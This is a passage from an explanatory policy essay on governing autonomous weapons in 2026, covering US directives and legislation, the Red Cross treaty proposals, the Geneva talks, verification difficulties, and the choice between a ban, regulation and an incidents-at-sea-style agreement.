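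On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version was due by 3 September, but none seems to have been published. Some updating is reasonable, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for revising the definitions without starting again. But the memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and people under pressure to deploy quickly may well treat slow tests as such barriers.

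In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidental attacks on American or allied troops. He added that if such an accident could make a host country close its bases to American forces, an enemy would have a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily tested weapon. That incentive makes testing against deception more valuable.

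The Senate's draft defence bill would go further than the directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its main provisions:

- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or end its operation.
- Weapons must keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.
- The existing review would become law, with specified criteria for testing.
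- The Pentagon would keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

These rules come closer to meaningful human control, and the database could be the most useful part, because near misses can reveal rare faults before they cause harm. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it gives more work to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds. The House version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from both versions. The Senate's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

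### The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva decision

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on target type, area, duration and number of attacks, and on use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

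The ban on unpredictable weapons would probably do more to prevent an accidental war than the ban on targeting people, because the most dangerous mistakes involve ships, aircraft and command posts. It would cover a weapon that changes its own targeting rules in the field. It might also cover a swarm set to fire back automatically, since its owners can't know how the other side's software will react.

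The Red Cross proposals are not law. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules over a two-year term, but they did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by Geo News. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, so the two-year term is a modest success for supporters of a treaty. But any of the 128 members can still block the result.

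On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

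The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Many of these drones may stay under remote control. A single headquarters could also make it easier to set common safety rules and track faults across the services. But neither task is in the published mission, and buying one design in large numbers would spread any fault in it more widely. If the schedule holds, the command will have operated for over a year by the time the Geneva experts finish.

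### Two objections to any limit

One objection is that states can't easily check whether a rival obeys a limit in software. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting, which its owner can change in minutes. States also won't show rivals their targeting software, because that would help the rivals deceive it.

Some limits leave physical evidence. An inspector can see how much ammunition a weapon carries, or whether it has an antenna or a mechanical fuze timer. Wreckage can also reveal software, as it did after the Zaporizhzhia strike, though a more careful manufacturer would have encrypted the memory.

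Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud suggested another partial answer in 2013. A weapon would record each engagement, and its owner would deposit a "hash" of the record with an international body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. After an incident, the owner could release the record, and others could check that nobody had altered it since the deposit. This would make a claim that "the machine did it" easier to believe, but it couldn't show that the owner had recorded the engagement honestly or deposited a hash for every record.

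The other objection is that a side that keeps people involved may lose to one that doesn't. The strength of this objection depends on the fight. Suppose two drones meet at close range and take turns shooting, and each shot destroys the other drone with probability h. The one that shoots first wins with probability

1 / (2 − h)

If h is 0.6, the first shooter wins about 71 per cent of the time. A side that always shoots second because it waits for approval would lose five drones for every two it destroyed, a ratio few commanders would accept for long.

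A strike on a parked truck loses almost nothing by waiting ten seconds for a person's approval. Needing a radio link is a bigger disadvantage, but last-mile guidance already removes much of it while a person still chooses the target. CSIS estimates that most strikes with such guidance already succeed, so an army would gain less by also removing the person, at least where a pilot can still get a drone close enough to choose a target. Control also has military value, because a weapon that attacks its own side's aircraft helps the enemy. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest in missile defence and in close fights between drones.

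### A ban, regulation or an incidents agreement

The best argument for a ban is that a simple prohibition creates a stigma. A government can explain away an attack outside an agreed search area more easily than the use of a forbidden weapon. In 1995, states agreed to an early ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, and no army is known to have used them widely since. But unlike blinding lasers, which were never very useful, a drone that can ignore jamming is clearly useful.

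A ban on all autonomous weapons would also outlaw the Phalanx, which saves sailors' lives and has never started a war. A ban on targeting people is more realistic but hard to verify, because a software update could switch the same drone from targeting trucks to targeting soldiers. Countries may also leave a ban when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which they had joined when they felt safer, because of the threat from Russia.

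Regulation lets states keep useful weapons, so they give up less than they would under a ban. Limits on area and duration that barely reduce a search drone's effectiveness are the most likely to survive a war, even without inspections, because commanders already want predictable weapons. Limits that would lose battles will probably fail when they matter most. For example, a navy facing eight missiles would ignore a treaty that required renewed approval after every attack. Limits are also harder to verify than a ban on a whole type of weapon, because an outsider would have to discover the settings used on a particular day.

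Confidence-building measures try to prevent misunderstandings without restricting the weapons themselves. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries' ships and aircraft had been shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other's formations, avoid simulating attacks, and signal their intentions. The two navies also met every year to discuss incidents. The agreement needed no inspectors because it did not limit the number or type of ships.

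A version for autonomous systems could set minimum distances between uncrewed craft and other countries' ships, require lights or radio signals that mark a craft as autonomous, and keep such craft out of certain areas. It could also require a government to report a malfunction quickly and temporarily ground weapons of the same type. The government's explanation would then be more credible, because it would be giving up the use of those weapons under a rule both sides had accepted before the crisis.

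This agreement would be much easier to verify, because a ship's radar can detect whether a drone came within 500 metres, and nobody has to know whether software or a pilot steered it. Each side would also give up little competitive advantage, because the rules would apply mainly before any fighting starts. This makes it the easiest of the three agreements to reach, but it would do little once a war had begun, and it wouldn't prevent weapons from malfunctioning.

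The original agreement worked partly because captains understood it and feared blame for breaking it. Fear of blame would not restrain a drone, so its programmers would have to turn phrases such as "safe distance" into exact rules, and its owners would have to want it to follow them. Even with the agreement in force, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in February 1988. The United States and China have held similar talks on safety at sea since 1998, but China cancelled them in August 2022, during a crisis over Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. During that gap, the two countries would have needed another channel to explain an incident involving an autonomous weapon.
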